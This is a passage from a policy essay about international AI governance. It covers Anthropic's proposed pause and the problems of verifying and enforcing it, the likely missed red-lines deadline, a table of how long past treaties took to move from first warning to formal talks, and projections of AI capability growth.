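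A related worry is that warnings from a leading American company could help it keep its lead. In *Is AI really getting out of control?*, Krasodomski (2026) commented on an Anthropic warning in September, advising readers to take it seriously but not to let it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with China.

Favaro and Clark had tried to answer doubts about their evidence in the essay. They conceded that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain, because it counts lines of code. They also described a future in which progress stalls, though they thought it unlikely. They accepted that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, is still much worse than people at choosing which problems to work on. But they expected rapid progress even if that never changes, because most research consists of small improvements that Claude can already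 make.

These answers don't address the financial incentives. Anthropic's promise to pause costs it no money until someone builds a way to verify that its rivals have paused too. Still, a company can help a treaty for selfish reasons, as DuPont helped the Montreal Protocol. Anthropic's support would be similarly valuable if it backed a specific limit that applied to its own models.

The more serious practical objection is that compliance would be hard to verify, and Favaro and Clark raised it themselves. They wrote that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, that the chips and electricity have many other uses, and that a developer who secretly continued during a pause could take the lead. They thought detecting a forbidden training run would be much harder than detecting violations of other arms agreements, and proving that nobody is cheating is harder still. They answered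 that verification is not impossible in principle, and promised that Anthropic would research it with others, discuss it with governments and rival companies, and publish the results.

They gave the INF Treaty as an example of a verification system that took decades to build. The history only partly supports this. Trust did take decades to build, but inspectors started work in July 1988, just over three years after Gorbachev came to power.

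An AI agreement might not be able to repeat that, because the missile inspectors counted large objects at sites each country had declared. Still, the example suggests that political will can make the process shorter than "decades" implies. It also shows why technical work could start before the politics changes, since the negotiators in 1987 could rely on satellites that both countries had used for years.

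Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. Favaro and Clark wrote that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what ends it and who decides, but they left all three open. They also did not suggest what should happen to a developer or country that cheats. They may have been wise to leave this for later, since Baruch's insistence on punishments that no country could veto destroyed much of the goodwill in the atomic energy talks. But until governments know how cheating would be handled, they cannot tell how much a pause would protect them.

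### Will governments meet the red-lines deadline?

States will almost certainly miss the call's deadline. The call asked for working limits with strong enforcement by the end of 2026, but as of 5 December, states had not begun to negotiate a general agreement on red lines. The Miami summit is the only G20 leaders' meeting left this year, and its host opposes new institutions. The United Nations Dialogue does not meet again until May 2027, and the Manchester Compact is a plan for the same year. The European Union has banned some uses of AI, but only in its own market.

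Diplomats did discuss two of the red lines the call gave as examples. One would keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The American and Chinese presidents had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should decide whether to use these weapons, but that was a political statement. A reference to human control did not survive the NPT review conference in May 2026. The other red line would limit autonomous weapons. In November, the parties to the CCW put off deciding whether to make any rules on them binding.

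The deadline gave governments 15 months to agree on the limits and put them into force, which was never realistic for a treaty. Only a few treaties, such as the undemanding Chernobyl convention, have gone from first proposal to entry into force that fast. A short deadline can still help get attention, and the call's organisers may have hoped for a political declaration first, but there hasn't been one.

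### How does this compare with earlier technologies?

AI reached the international agenda quickly. The Bletchley summit took place about seven months after the pause letter, compared with 18 months between *Losing Humanity* and the first talks on autonomous weapons. Governments usually take much longer to move from discussing a subject to negotiating a treaty. The table shows the time from the first prominent call or warning to the start of formal talks, or to the decision to hold them.

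| Subject | First call or warning | Formal talks or decision to hold them | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | May 1944 | June 1946 | 2.1 |
| Landmines | October 1992 | October 1996 | 4.0 |
| Nuclear tests | April 1954 | October 1958 | 4.5 |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | October 1958 | August 1965 | 6.8 |
| Ozone layer | June 1974 | January 1982 | 7.6 |
| Arms trade | May 1997 | December 2009 | 12.5 |
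| Autonomous weapons | November 2012 | None yet on a binding treaty | Over 14 |
| Frontier AI | March 2023 | None yet | 3.7 so far |

By this measure, AI is not late. Only the talks on atomic energy had started by the same point, and they failed. The comparison may make AI look slower than it is, because it counts from the pause letter, which was mainly a request to companies. Only 1.2 years have passed since the red-lines call, which did ask for an international agreement. But the table mostly leaves out proposals that never led to formal talks, and an AI treaty could be one of them.

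In a Chatham House report, Wilkinson (2026) argues that global AI governance may advance rapidly only after a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over an AI system. The report's examples are Chernobyl, the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to new international banking standards, and the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack. WannaCry is a weaker example because one of its main effects was to strengthen national authorities. COVID-19 is a reason not to rely on this idea, since the pandemic agreement is still not open for signature.

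If formal talks on frontier AI began in 2027 and took the usual three to eight years from the start of bargaining to entry into force, a treaty would begin to bind its members between 2030 and 2035. AI would keep advancing in the meantime. According to Favaro and Clark, the best Claude model in March 2024 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take a person four minutes. Two years later, the best Claude model had the same chance of completing 12-hour tasks. That 180-fold increase took less time than the Council of Europe's convention has gone without entering into force.

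The length of the tasks AI can do, measured by how long they take a person, is estimated to be doubling about every four months. If that pace held for three more years, the length would double nine times, or grow about 500-fold, and AI could do work that takes a person roughly three years. The trend may well break before then, but negotiators who started in 2027 could not know whether it would, so they would have to write limits that made sense either way.
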